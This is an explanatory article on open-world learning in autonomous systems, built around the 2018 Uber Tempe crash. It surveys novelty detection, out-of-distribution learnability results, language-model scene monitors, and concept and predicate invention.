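# How autonomous systems learn new concepts and adopt new objectives in situations their designers did not foresee

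## What a system knows at design time and what it may have to learn later

An autonomous system is a machine or program that pursues goals with little or no human help. Examples include driverless cars, planetary rovers and software agents built on language models. The designers of such a system must decide in advance what kinds of things it will recognise, how it will expect them to behave and what it should try to achieve. They write some of these decisions into the code and introduce others through the training data. When the system encounters something these decisions do not cover, it may fail, stop and wait for help, or try to learn what it lacks. Researchers study that kind of learning under names such as open-world AI and open-world learning. They ask how a system could form a new concept or adopt a new objective without its designers' help, and what reason anyone would have to rely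 on the result.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with an operator at the wheel to oversee it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's recordings, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the last seconds before the crash almost step by step.

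The car carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software classified every object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist, or "other" if the object was unknown. It then predicted the object's path from the typical goal of things in that class and from the object's past positions. For instance, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" and treated it as stationary. It also assigned pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions.

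| Seconds before impact | Class given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other by turns | Along the neighbouring lane and standing still by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
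| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. Avoiding her would now have required braking harder than the software's limits allowed, so it did nothing for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried about false alarms. The software then sounded an alert and prepared to slow down gently, but the car hit her at 39 mph.

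No sensor had failed, and the car had tracked her for more than five seconds. But it had no way of describing what she was doing because, according to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The investigators nonetheless attributed the probable cause to the operator, who had been looking at her phone, and counted Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Another safeguard can prevent a death even when a car has such a gap in what it can represent. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. When Volvo simulated the crash with that system on, assuming ideal sensors, the car missed the woman in 17 of 20 variants and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

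The terms that researchers use for such failures all have an instance here. A *concept* is a distinction a system can represent and use, such as a class of object, a property, a relation or a kind of action. Uber's software had the concept of a pedestrian; it lacked crossing in mid-block as a thing pedestrians set out to do. An *objective*, or goal, is a condition the system tries to reach or to maintain: finishing the route, say, or keeping clear of people. (The "goals" that Uber's software assigned to other road users were predictions about them, and so no objectives of the car.)

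A *design-time assumption* is anything the designers took for granted about the environment or the task, in code or in training data. In Tempe, the assumption was that pedestrians cross at crosswalks. Probably no one at Uber believed this. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, their training included avoiding motorised dummies that stood in for jaywalkers, and the fleet had already driven that route about 50,000 times. The assumption was only in the software. *Novelty* therefore means a change or situation that breaks a design-time assumption on which the system's behaviour depends, even if people find it familiar. A car painted a colour never before used on a car is not a novelty if the software ignores colour.

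An *open world* is an environment whose objects, rules and events nobody can list completely in advance. A city street is one; a chessboard under fixed rules is not. Engineers try to fence off a manageable part of the open world by stating an operational design domain, the conditions for which they built the system. Weyns and Andersson (2023), in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, give the idea a formal shape. For a system S they write

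ODD_S = {(u, c) | (u, c) satisfies (R, B, C), c ∈ C, u ∈ U}

where c is a context the system may operate in, u is how useful the system is in that context, and R, B and C are the requirements, the constraints and the range of contexts the designers had in mind. Their example is a network of battery-powered sensors that can carry 30 data packets a second when radio interference is slight and 10 at the worst level of interference it was built for. If interference rises, the network can switch its transmitters to a higher power setting, and it stays inside the set. If its users want 40 packets a second, no setting will do. Somebody has to add a new mechanism and so enlarge the set, a process that the two call evolution and describe as still, "in essence, human-driven".

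Every system has such a domain, on this account, whether or not anyone has written it down, and often no one can write it down completely. The Tempe crash supports this account, because the condition that failed was not among Uber's stated limits. The car was within those limits. It was on a mapped route, on a dry road and within the permitted 45 mph, and no rule prohibited driving at night.

### Stored knowledge and missing knowledge

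Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in France, has proposed an architecture, or plan of parts and their connections, for an autonomous agent that could notice such a gap and fill it. In *Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2018) arranges five functions around a shared store, the Knowledge Repository. Perception interprets sensor data. Reflection builds and updates a model of the surroundings, goal management picks the goals that fit the situation, and planning works out how to reach them. Self-adaptation supervises the other four functions and can change their parameters, or add and remove goals.

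Before the system runs, its designers put maps, goals, and methods for monitoring and learning into the knowledge store, along with the types of agents and objects the system may meet and a description of how each behaves. The system adds other knowledge as it runs, such as a detected fault, an estimate of how long a process usually takes, or the resolution of an ambiguous reading. Most of this run-time knowledge fills in fields that the designers defined. Sifakis states that a change in the surroundings should match a pattern already in the store if the agent is to update its model, so the agent has no way to incorporate a change that matches none.

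A system's *ontology* is the full set of kinds of things and properties it uses to describe its world. Its *world model* represents how the environment changes, with and without the system's own actions. The *action model* is the part of the world model that covers those actions. It gives the conditions under which an action is possible (its preconditions) and what the action changes (its effects). An *expectation* is a statement about what the system should observe if the world model and the plan are right.

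Sifakis's account of planning shows why a gap in the world model is so dangerous. It treats the environment as a network of states connected by transitions. The agent controls some transitions, such as braking, but not others, such as another car pulling out. A plan is a part of the network that contains no bad states, that no uncontrollable transition leads out of, and from which the agent can reach its target. This guarantees that the agent stays safe whatever the environment does, but only for transitions included in the model. If the designers left out a pedestrian crossing mid-block, the planner can return a plan that is correct according to the model but could kill someone, and checking the plan more carefully against the model will not reveal the problem.

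In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (September 2026), Sifakis regroups the functions into a perception module, a reactive module that responds to the outside world, and a proactive module that manages the agent's own needs, for example by setting the goal of recharging when the battery runs low. He also separates invariant goals, such as avoiding collisions, which must hold at every moment, from transient goals, such as parking the car, which the agent can drop once it has reached them.

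The newer paper distinguishes two tasks that people easily lump together as "learning". One is to find the right piece of knowledge among what the agent already has, such as what is known about a type of obstacle it has just spotted. This is already hard, because a search by similarity may return related material without the one fact that matters, while a search through a structured graph of facts needs a precise query, which the agent can write only if it already knows what is relevant. The other task is to discover knowledge for situations that nobody anticipated, when the answer is not in the agent's stored knowledge. The agent may need new concepts and relations to understand the situation, and new competencies or goals to decide what to do. Creating a goal that the system was not given is called *goal formulation*. Sifakis calls discovery the most challenging form of adaptation, because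 the agent has to recognise the limits of its own knowledge before it can do anything about them. Eight years earlier, he had already listed understanding never-encountered situations and creating new goals among the barriers between machine and human autonomy.

These are design proposals with no experiments behind them, and the distinction between failing to retrieve knowledge and lacking it is useful only if it helps classify real cases. The Tempe crash involved both problems. The software had a stored "pedestrian" class but never applied it. If it had consistently classified the woman as a pedestrian, the NTSB notes, it might have predicted from her movement alone that she would cross. But the system did not have mid-block crossing stored as a pedestrian's goal, and only new knowledge could fill that gap. The two problems are difficult to distinguish from within the system, because a classification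 that alternates between vehicle, bicycle and "other" could result from a poor view of a familiar object or a good view of an unfamiliar one.

### From "unforeseen" to eight kinds of novelty

*A conceptual foundation for autonomous learning in unforeseen situations* (Kennedy, 1998) defines an unforeseen situation as one that an agent's internal representation does not take into account but that shows up as anomalous sensor readings. The agent then has to recognize that the situation is new, instead of assigning it to an existing category, and learn concepts under which a similar situation will no longer be anomalous. A large difference between what the agent expects and what it senses indicates that it needs a new concept. Uber's software failed to recognize that its situation was new and instead assigned the woman to one existing category after another.

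Two decades later, Langley (2019) restated the matter as a research problem in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, a paper for the 2020 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The inputs are an agent architecture, expertise that works acceptably in some range of environments, and limited experience of an environment in which sudden, unannounced changes have made performance worse. The task is to find when the changes happened and what revised expertise would make performance acceptable again. Langley's example is an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal water that strays into a region with unfamiliar kelp, distorted sonar echoes and a volcanic vent whose chemistry damages its batteries. To survive there, the vehicle must continue its task, monitor for departures from its expectations, identify which part of its expertise is at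 fault, and repair it.

Langley argued that researchers had studied each of these abilities separately but had not combined them in one system. The formulation assumes that changes last long enough to be worth learning and leave most of the environment as it was, so that the agent can revise parts of its knowledge instead of relearning everything. It does not help an agent whose environment changes faster than the agent can revise its expertise.

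Langley drew on the plans for SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2019 to 2023. The programme aimed to find principles for describing novelty, build systems that could cope with it and test them in several domains. Its early plans listed nine kinds of novelty. The final list has eight, and *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates each with a change to chess.

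| Kind | What is new | Chess example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without a will of their own | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Beings or systems that act by choice | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | How outside agents behave | The opponent takes more time per move |
| Relations | Static relationships between several entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares |
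| Interactions | Behaviour that affects several entities | Capturing a piece also costs the captor a piece |
| Environment | Features that belong to no particular entity | Every three turns all pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | What outside agents are trying to achieve | To win, a player must capture one piece of each type |
| Events | Chains of change that no agent directly wills | Captured pieces return to the game after a delay |

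The examples differ greatly in how much of a player's knowledge they make useless. A slower opponent leaves all of it intact, whereas a new condition for winning makes most opening theory worthless. The kinds also overlap, since a woman crossing mid-block could count as a new goal of an outside agent or as a new interaction between pedestrians and cars. "Goals" here covers objectives that change around the system, but the list does not address whether the system should then adopt a new objective itself.

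Holder and colleagues use the term "open-world AI" only for systems that detect such changes and adapt to them on their own, quickly and from little experience. They exclude the usual practice with driverless cars, in which a fleet gathers data, developers retrain the software and a new version goes out. Uber fixed its software in this slower way. The company stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on December 20, 2018. By then its software could include crossing the road among the possible goals of a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk, and it kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

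A car with five seconds to react cannot wait nine months for engineers to add a missing concept. But that time let engineers choose the concept, outside reviewers examine the company's procedures, and the company restart testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. A system that changes its own knowledge on the road skips those checks unless others replace them.

### Three questions of soundness

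Learned knowledge is *sound* if what the system concludes from it holds in the real environment, within a stated tolerance. It is *complete* for a task if it suffices to find a solution whenever one exists. Knowledge can be sound but incomplete. For example, a car that draws no conclusions about pedestrians draws no false ones, but it cannot drive through a town. Sifakis observed in 2018 that it is not always possible to establish rigorously that an agent's knowledge is true. Mathematical results offer the most assurance, while much of what machines learn from data is empirical, like common sense, and is useful without being proved. Sifakis's 2026 architecture keeps an agent's knowledge in an explicit store that people can inspect, but he concedes that this does not make the knowledge correct.

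A useful new concept marks a stable difference in the world, so the things it groups together keep behaving alike at other times and places. Kennedy's criterion, that similar situations should stop being anomalous, is too weak to test for this, because a broad enough category will absorb any anomaly. Uber's system, for example, put every unknown object in the category "other" and predicted by default that it would stay put, which was wrong for anything that walked.

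A system can test a revised world model by checking its predictions against what happens. A car that has learned how people push bicycles across roads can compare where it expected a person to be with where the person is a second later. But this tests the model only on the cases the car meets, and accurate predictions about adults at walking pace are weak evidence that it can predict how a running child will move. A *run-time monitor*, a component that checks the system's state or actions while it operates and can intervene, may catch an error that the model's past predictions gave no reason to expect. Volvo's emergency braking was such a monitor, and it could stop the car without any prediction from Uber's software.

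A new objective should serve what people want, and even accurate predictions cannot show whether it does. Sifakis writes that a world model can indicate what might happen, but not "what the agent *should* do". Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking was reasonably meant to spare people violent stops for hazards that were not there. A car that learned to avoid needless braking could have arrived at much the same rule, and thousands of smooth trips would have counted in the rule's favour. But those trips could not have shown how much risk to a pedestrian a smoother ride was worth. Somebody has to make that judgement about what people want from the car before the objective can count as sound.

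## Detecting that a design assumption has failed

A system can detect a failed assumption only if what it senses differs from what it predicted. In Tempe, each time Uber's software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record that would have exposed such a mismatch. Systems that do compare predictions with observations use two main signals: a false expectation, and a run of observations that are improbable under a statistical model.

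### Violated expectations

Most work on expectations comes from goal reasoning, the study of agents that can create and change their own goals. *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy* (Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox, 2020) describes a cycle in which an agent detects a discrepancy between expectation and observation, explains it, formulates new goals and selects one to pursue. An agent that detects no discrepancy never reaches the other three steps, so its choice of what to check matters a great deal.

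Suppose an agent must leave two beacons switched on. It switches on beacon 1, but while it is walking to beacon 2, someone switches beacon 1 off. The agent then switches on beacon 2. *Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder, 2019) distinguishes six forms of expectation, only some of which would let the agent notice that beacon 1 is off.

| Form | What the agent checks | Weakness |
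|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Effects of the last action, preconditions of the next | Misses beacon 1 going dark later |
| State | Every fact in the predicted state | Raises an alarm over mud on a path the agent will not use |
| Informed | Accumulated effects of the agent's own actions | Leaves out conditions the agent found in place and will need |
| Goal regression | The facts that the rest of the plan needs | Requires a known goal and a finished plan; may check the wrong facts after replanning |
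| Goldilocks | The facts needed to finish the plan with all its accumulated effects | May check effects that nobody wanted |
| Metacognitive | The agent's own reasoning, for example that every discrepancy gets an explanation | A human expert has to write it |

The agent computes state expectations forwards. If s is the state before an action a, the expected next state is (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), where del(a) is the set of facts that a makes false and add(a) is the set it makes true. Goal regression works backwards. If the facts R must hold after a, then (R \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a) must hold before it, where pre(a) is the set of a's preconditions. In the example, R starts as "beacon 1 on, beacon 2 on". Stepping back over the last action gives "beacon 1 on, agent at beacon 2", and stepping back over the walk gives "beacon 1 on, agent at beacon 1, path clear". No smaller set of facts would guarantee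 that the rest of the plan works.

Checking takes time and power. Dannenhauer and colleagues prove that choosing the adequate set of checks that uses the least time and power is PSPACE-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. As a compromise, they propose that the agent verify its accumulated effects only every 2, 5, 10 or 20 actions, verify the latest action each time, and recheck the goal before stopping. An agent that put out a fire some time ago would then discover if the fire had reignited.

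Expectations about quantities need some tolerance. If a vehicle's fuel level is between l and u before a trip of length d that burns f(d), the agent can expect a level between l − f(d) and u − f(d) afterward and ignore any value in that interval. The agent derives all its expectations from its action model and states them in that model's terms, so it cannot expect anything the model has no terms for.

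### Surprise as a number

True-or-false expectations work better for a beacon than for a door that sometimes sticks, because the door's behavior is uncertain. For uncertain events, the usual measure is *surprisal*, −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the system's model gave to the observation x. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and each extra bit means the observation was half as probable.

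A delivery robot's model might give a door a 99% chance of opening at each attempt. A success then has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.99, or 0.014 bits, and a failure has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.01, or 6.6 bits. If failures are independent, their probabilities multiply and their surprisals add, so three failures in a row have a surprisal of about 20 bits, the same as a one-in-a-million event. This figure depends heavily on the failures being independent. If a door that has just failed has a 90% chance of failing again, perhaps because someone has left a trolley against it, the three failures together have a surprisal of only 6.9 bits.

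Even 20 bits of surprise do not show that something has changed unless there is another explanation to compare with bad luck. Suppose someone locks one door in a thousand before the robot arrives, and a locked door never opens. The probability that the robot meets a locked door and fails three times is then about one in a thousand, while the probability that it meets an unlocked door and fails three times by chance is about one in a million. After three failures, a lock is therefore about a thousand times more likely than bad luck.

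An alarm that goes off at every failure has a false-alarm rate of 1%, because a working door fails to open that often. At 1,000 checks an hour, that is 240 false alarms a day, and whoever answers them will have trouble spotting the one door that is really locked. Waiting for three failures in a row reduces the false alarms to about one every six weeks, if failures are independent, but the system then has to try a locked door two more times before the alarm goes off.

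### From surprise to an alarm

Change-point detection applies the same trade-off to long streams of data. It looks for a lasting shift in average surprisal instead of reacting to single readings. While the door works, surprisal averages 0.08 bits per attempt. If the door begins to fail half the time, the average rises to 3.3 bits.

*Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, by Holder, Eaves and colleagues, describes OTACON, a system that detects changes in homes fitted with motion, door, light and temperature sensors. OTACON works alongside a classifier that labels what the inhabitant is doing, such as cooking or sleeping. It first uses the classifier's training data to build a probabilistic model of how the sensor features vary together. The model sorts past observations into categories without fixing their number, so it leaves some probability for a category not yet seen. OTACON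 then computes the surprisal of each new observation and passes it to a change-point detector, which keeps a probability for every possible "run length", the time since the last change. When new surprisals stop resembling earlier ones, probability moves towards short run lengths. Once the probability of a change passes a threshold, OTACON uses the most likely run length to estimate when the change happened. If the classifier's performance has suffered, OTACON then drops the data from before the change and retrains the classifier on what follows.

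Each trial covered 200 days of sensor data, partly synthetic but modelled on real homes. A lasting change began at a random point between days 30 and 50, and OTACON's developers did not know what the changes would be. There were 90 trials for each of the eight kinds of novelty in the SAIL-ON list. In the table, a correct alarm means that the first alarm in a trial came after the change.

| Change in the home | Trials with a correct alarm | Trials with a premature alarm | Average delay, in days |
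|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sensors come on | 17% | 0% | 103 |
| Habits shift by months | 94% | 3% | 14 |
| Another person's behaviour appears | 90% | 2% | 7 |
| Sensors in one room go dead | 17% | 1% | 95 |
| Visitors arrive | 91% | 9% | 1 |
| Cold makes motion sensors misfire | 57% | 11% | 37 |
| Inhabitant pretends to go out | 87% | 0% | 19 |
| Daily routine speeds up | 22% | 0% | 48 |

The three changes that OTACON usually missed had little effect on the classifier's accuracy. The delays matter more, because taking 19 days to detect a new pattern may be too slow for a system that monitors a frail person, even if it is acceptable for one that adjusts the heating.

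Holder, Eaves and colleagues also ran two standard drift detectors, which they had to tune because the default settings raised alarms almost immediately. The first monitors the classifier's error rate, and even after tuning it gave premature alarms in 76% to 100% of trials, depending on the change. The second tests each sensor feature separately, and it gave premature alarms in more than 60% of trials for five of the eight changes. On the cold-weather change, however, this simpler detector beat OTACON on every measure, with 90% correct alarms, 9% premature alarms and a delay of 30 days. Cold disturbs all the motion sensors at once, which may explain the result, since this detector counts how many features have drifted.

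### Detectors attached to world models

OTACON rates observations after they arrive. A robot with a learned world model can also rate predicted future states before it acts. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) describes a system called WM-VAE that does this. Its world model turns a camera image into a compressed description and predicts how each action would change that description. A planner tries many random action sequences in the model and favours those that end near a goal image.

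A planner that searches this way can settle on a sequence that looks good only because the model is wrong about it. WM-VAE therefore adds a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its inputs and rebuild them. Because it trains on the same images as the world model, it rebuilds familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly. The planner minimises

L = L_goal + w Σ L_rec

where L_goal is the distance between the final predicted state and the goal, L_rec is the rebuilding error at each predicted state, and w sets how much unfamiliarity counts.

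In simulation, a robot arm pushed small particles, pushed a rope and moved a cloth. Adding the penalty to the planner reduced the final distance from the goal by 7% for the particles, 27% for the rope and 42% for the cloth. These are averages over only five scenes per task, and they use the best of the four non-zero penalty weights that Jing and Boularias tried for each. At the lowest weight, the robot did worse on the particle task than with no penalty. Jing and Boularias acknowledge that the penalty also steers the robot away from everything it has not seen. That is sensible when a robot has to finish a job with an imperfect model, but to learn about something new it must go where the penalty is high.

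*RC-NF* (2026) applies a related idea during execution. It trains a probability model of robot and object motion only on successful runs, so nobody has to list possible failures in advance, and scores each new movement by its probability density under this model.

### Language models as monitors

How unusual a scene is may have little to do with how much it matters. A truck carrying traffic lights is made up of familiar objects, but a self-driving car may obey the lights and stop on a motorway. Several groups therefore use language models, or vision-language models, which also accept images, to judge whether a scene makes sense.

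One obstacle is detecting the failure quickly enough to respond. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a two-stage method. A fast detector compares a numerical summary of the current scene with summaries of earlier ones and flags the scene if its anomaly score exceeds the 95th percentile of past scores. This threshold also flags about 5% of ordinary scenes, so a slower language model then assesses whether the anomaly calls for a safety response. Having GPT-4 reason step by step before answering raised the accuracy of this assessment by 11% and reduced false positives.

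Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, made a single vision-language model fast enough to run beside a car's main software. They stored the 7-billion-parameter model's weights in 4 bits each and sped up its computation, which reduced the time per check from about 25 seconds to half a second. The car in the Tempe crash had 5.6 seconds in all to respond. The model processes five frames covering five seconds of video and outputs only "Normal" or "Anomaly". If it outputs "Anomaly", a fail-safe system takes control.

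The model was fast but not very accurate. On still images of intact and damaged roads, 83% of its alarms were correct, but it caught only 47% of the damaged roads. On video, it caught only 10.6% of anomalies. All three figures come from a different 4-bit format from the one that produced the half-second result. A detector can also score well for the wrong reason. In the same experiment, a conventional detector separated the intact roads from the damaged ones almost perfectly, but the two sets of images came from different collections, shot with different cameras. Runwal and colleagues conclude that the detector had learned to recognise the source of the picture.

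Other designs give the language model a narrower task. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives it a written description of the road scene and asks for a label and a confidence score, so the model cannot detect anything the description leaves out. In *OLED* (2026), a language model writes rules for a robot's task beforehand, and a visual model checks them while the robot works. If the task is to put a pen on a plate, the visual model must confirm that the robot has picked up the pen and is still holding it. These rules are expectations in the goal-reasoning sense, but they come from a language model's general knowledge instead of an action model. They can therefore cover things the robot's designers never wrote down, but any rule the language model omits leaves a gap, as an incomplete action model does.

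### Changes that detectors miss

No calculation on sensor readings can detect a change that leaves the probabilities of those readings the same. For example, the homes in the OTACON study had a door sensor on the medicine cabinet, which records the same event whether the inhabitant swallows the pills or throws them away. To tell the difference, the system would need another sensor or would have to ask the inhabitant.

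Reducing readings to surprisals can hide even a change that the sensors record. Suppose people pass through a door equally often in each direction, and the model treats each passage as independent. Every passage then has a surprisal of 1 bit, and this stays the same if everyone starts leaving and nobody comes back. OTACON has some protection against this because it also monitors the classifier's outputs and accuracy.

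Classifiers can also be confident about inputs unlike any they were trained on. This is a problem for out-of-distribution detection, which means identifying inputs that don't come from the training distribution. Many methods do this by checking whether a classifier is unsure of its label, or whether its internal features are far from those of the training data. But a network that has learned only to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane a dog if the airplane shares the features that distinguish dogs from cats. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 image classifiers with the alarm threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, the methods based on uncertainty also passed more than 60% of the unfamiliar images.

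When a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs, a detector using its features did little better than guessing at recognizing them as new. It scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network's features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. Larger models trained on more data did better, but even with the largest, some novel images had features that no detector could tell apart from those of familiar images.

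One remedy is to add a class for "anything else", much as Uber's software had "other", but this can work poorly for new objects that resemble a known class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network then put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

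The criticism also applies to surprisal, because a low p(x) does not show how probable x would be under the novel source. Suppose familiar readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Readings of 2 and −2 are equally surprising under the familiar curve, so an alarm based on surprisal treats them alike. Yet the novel source is about 7 times as likely as the familiar one to produce a 2, and about 400 times less likely to produce a −2. This objection applies most strongly to judgments about single inputs. A detector that follows a stream for days can detect a lasting change in how often each kind of reading occurs, provided the change alters the surprisals.

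### When detection can be learned at all

A detector usually has to learn from familiar examples alone, since nobody can supply samples of what nobody foresaw. In 2022 Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, worked out when that is possible. If a fraction α of the inputs is novel, a detection rule h has the risk

R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

where R_in and R_out are its average losses on familiar and novel inputs. Detection counts as learnable over a set of possible worlds if one algorithm, given more and more familiar examples, brings this risk as close as desired to the lowest that the available rules allow, at the same guaranteed rate in all of those worlds.

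The training examples carry no information about α, so one rule has to be nearly the best for familiar and novel inputs at once. This is generally impossible where the two kinds overlap, because for an input that both sources can produce, "familiar" is the better answer if novelty is rare and "novel" is better if it is common. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is often unlearnable even without overlap. For standard neural networks, they found it learnable across all cases without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Images from a digital camera meet this condition, but no training set comes close to covering them all. They also identified favourable cases, such as novel inputs that lie at a clear distance from everything familiar. An extended version of the paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proved similar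 limits for a performance measure that does not depend on α or on any alarm threshold.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reached a more hopeful answer by relaxing the definition of learnability. They let the number of training examples needed depend on the world the detector is in, instead of requiring one number that suffices for every world. Even then, a lack of overlap between familiar and novel inputs is not enough, which disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper. But detection becomes learnable if a gap wider than a known distance τ separates the two. The detector accepts any input within τ of a training example and flags the rest. It never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate. If the familiar inputs also fit inside a region of known size, one number of examples suffices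 for every world.

The two suggest that detectors work in practice because real data often have convenient properties of this kind. But the dogs that looked like cats to a network show that the gap can vanish in the features a detector uses. A detector also needs a value for τ, and a designer who sets it makes another design-time assumption, which the familiar examples cannot confirm.

A detector that adjusts itself as conditions drift still needs such an assumption. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves this by comparing two worlds that a detector without labels cannot tell apart. Suppose the detector may raise false alarms on at most 1% of familiar inputs, and the scores that used to mark the most unusual 1% now appear in 10.9% of inputs. In the first world, familiar inputs have drifted and nothing is novel, so the detector may flag only 1% of all inputs,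 or about one in eleven of the high-scoring ones. In the second, a tenth of the inputs are novel and all of them score high. The detector must treat high-scoring inputs the same way in both worlds, so it catches only about 9% of the novel ones. To do better, it needs labels for some inputs or an assumption that rules out one of the worlds.

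## Forming a concept the system did not have

A system can detect that its model has failed and still lack the concept it needs. An alarm in Tempe would not have given Uber's software the concept of mid-block crossing.

### A goal outside the conceptual space

Gizzi, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents*, describe this kind of gap in terms of an agent's *conceptual space* C, the set of all the concepts it has. They count as a concept any state the agent can represent, such as "box in the top left square", and any action it can take. A goal is unachievable if C is insufficient for reaching it. Creative problem solving then means applying some function f to the current space to obtain a new one,

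C′ = f(C), with C′ ⊈ C,

in which the agent can reach the goal. The condition C′ ⊈ C requires at least one concept that the old space lacked, so putting familiar concepts together into a longer plan does not count.

Their example is a robot in a room of three by three squares, with a box in front of the exit. The robot can represent which square it is on and which square the box is on, and it can move to a square or push the box to an empty square. To get out, it pushes the box aside and leaves. Gizzi and colleagues then add a switch that keeps the lights off only while something holds it down, and they change the goal to being outside with the lights off. A standard planner now reports failure, because no action in C presses a switch and no state in C represents a switch being down. To solve the problem, the robot must push the box onto the switch and leave it there, which requires a third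 action, "push box onto switch", whose effect is that the switch is pressed.

The robot's motors could have done this from the start, but its description of pushing allowed a box to move only to an empty square. Dropping the word "empty" would not have been enough, because the planner would still have had no reason to put the box on that square. The robot might find the reason by pushing the box around until the lights went out. This is quick with one box and nine squares, but ten identical boxes on a hundred squares have about 17 trillion arrangements. Gizzi and colleagues therefore regard blind exploration as impractical in large spaces, and they leave f for particular methods to define. These methods differ mainly in the evidence they start from, which may be unlabelled observations, the robot's own successes and failures, or corrections from someone who knows more.

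### Grouping unrecognised inputs into a class

Class discovery starts from the observations that a novelty detector has set aside. The system describes each observation's features as a list of numbers and groups observations with similar lists. When a group is large enough, the system asks a person to name it, then retrains its classifier to recognise the group as a new class. The computer scientists Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult called this cycle of detecting, labelling and adding classes "open-world recognition".

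False alarms can far outnumber the new images that a system sets aside for grouping. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images show something new. At the average rates that Li, Lu and colleagues measured for uncertainty-based detectors, a system would set aside 495 familiar images and fewer than 40 new ones, so more than nine in ten would be familiar. Grouping can still work if the new images lie close together and the false alarms are scattered. It works less well if the false alarms have something in common, such as poor light, because they may form their own group.

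The features also limit which groups the system can find. If the features of dogs and cats overlap, no grouping method will separate them. Even good features don't determine how narrow the classes should be. The same pictures could support a class of trucks, trucks carrying road equipment, or trucks carrying traffic lights, and the person who supplies the label usually chooses among them.

A system may need more than a correct label to plan. Suppose Uber's software had grouped its images of people pushing bicycles and an engineer had named the group. The software would have recognised the woman, but it would have needed more data to predict where someone in that group was going. The robot in the nine-square room would gain even less from a label, since it already recognises the box and needs to learn how the box can affect a switch.

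### Inventing a property or relation

A *predicate* is a yes-or-no property of an object, or a relation between objects, such as Holding(robot, jug). Planners use predicates to state the preconditions and effects of actions. In predicate invention, a program searches for new predicates and keeps those that make planning work. It starts with skills (such as picking and placing), a way to detect objects, and a record of what happened when the robot used its skills. It produces the predicates, a classifier for each that determines whether it is true, and action models written in terms of the predicates.

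*VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model to write candidate predicates as short Python programs. A program can read the robot's measurements, such as how far its gripper is open. It can also send the vision-language model a question about the camera image, such as whether a jug is inside a coffee machine. The robot starts with almost no preconditions for its skills, so many of its early plans fail, and it records the states in which each skill worked or failed. The vision-language model receives examples of both and proposes a property that separates them. It also proposes properties that changed while a skill was running and builds new predicates out of existing ones.

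Many of the candidates are useless, and keeping them all would make the action models fit coincidences in a small record of attempts. A search therefore starts with the predicates in the goal and adds one candidate at a time. Early on, it scores each set of predicates by how well the resulting action models classify past attempts, with a small penalty for each predicate. The models should allow a skill where it succeeded and rule it out where it failed. In one run, a simulated robot learning to make coffee had 800 failed plans at the start and none after eight rounds, and it had kept 9 of 46 candidates.

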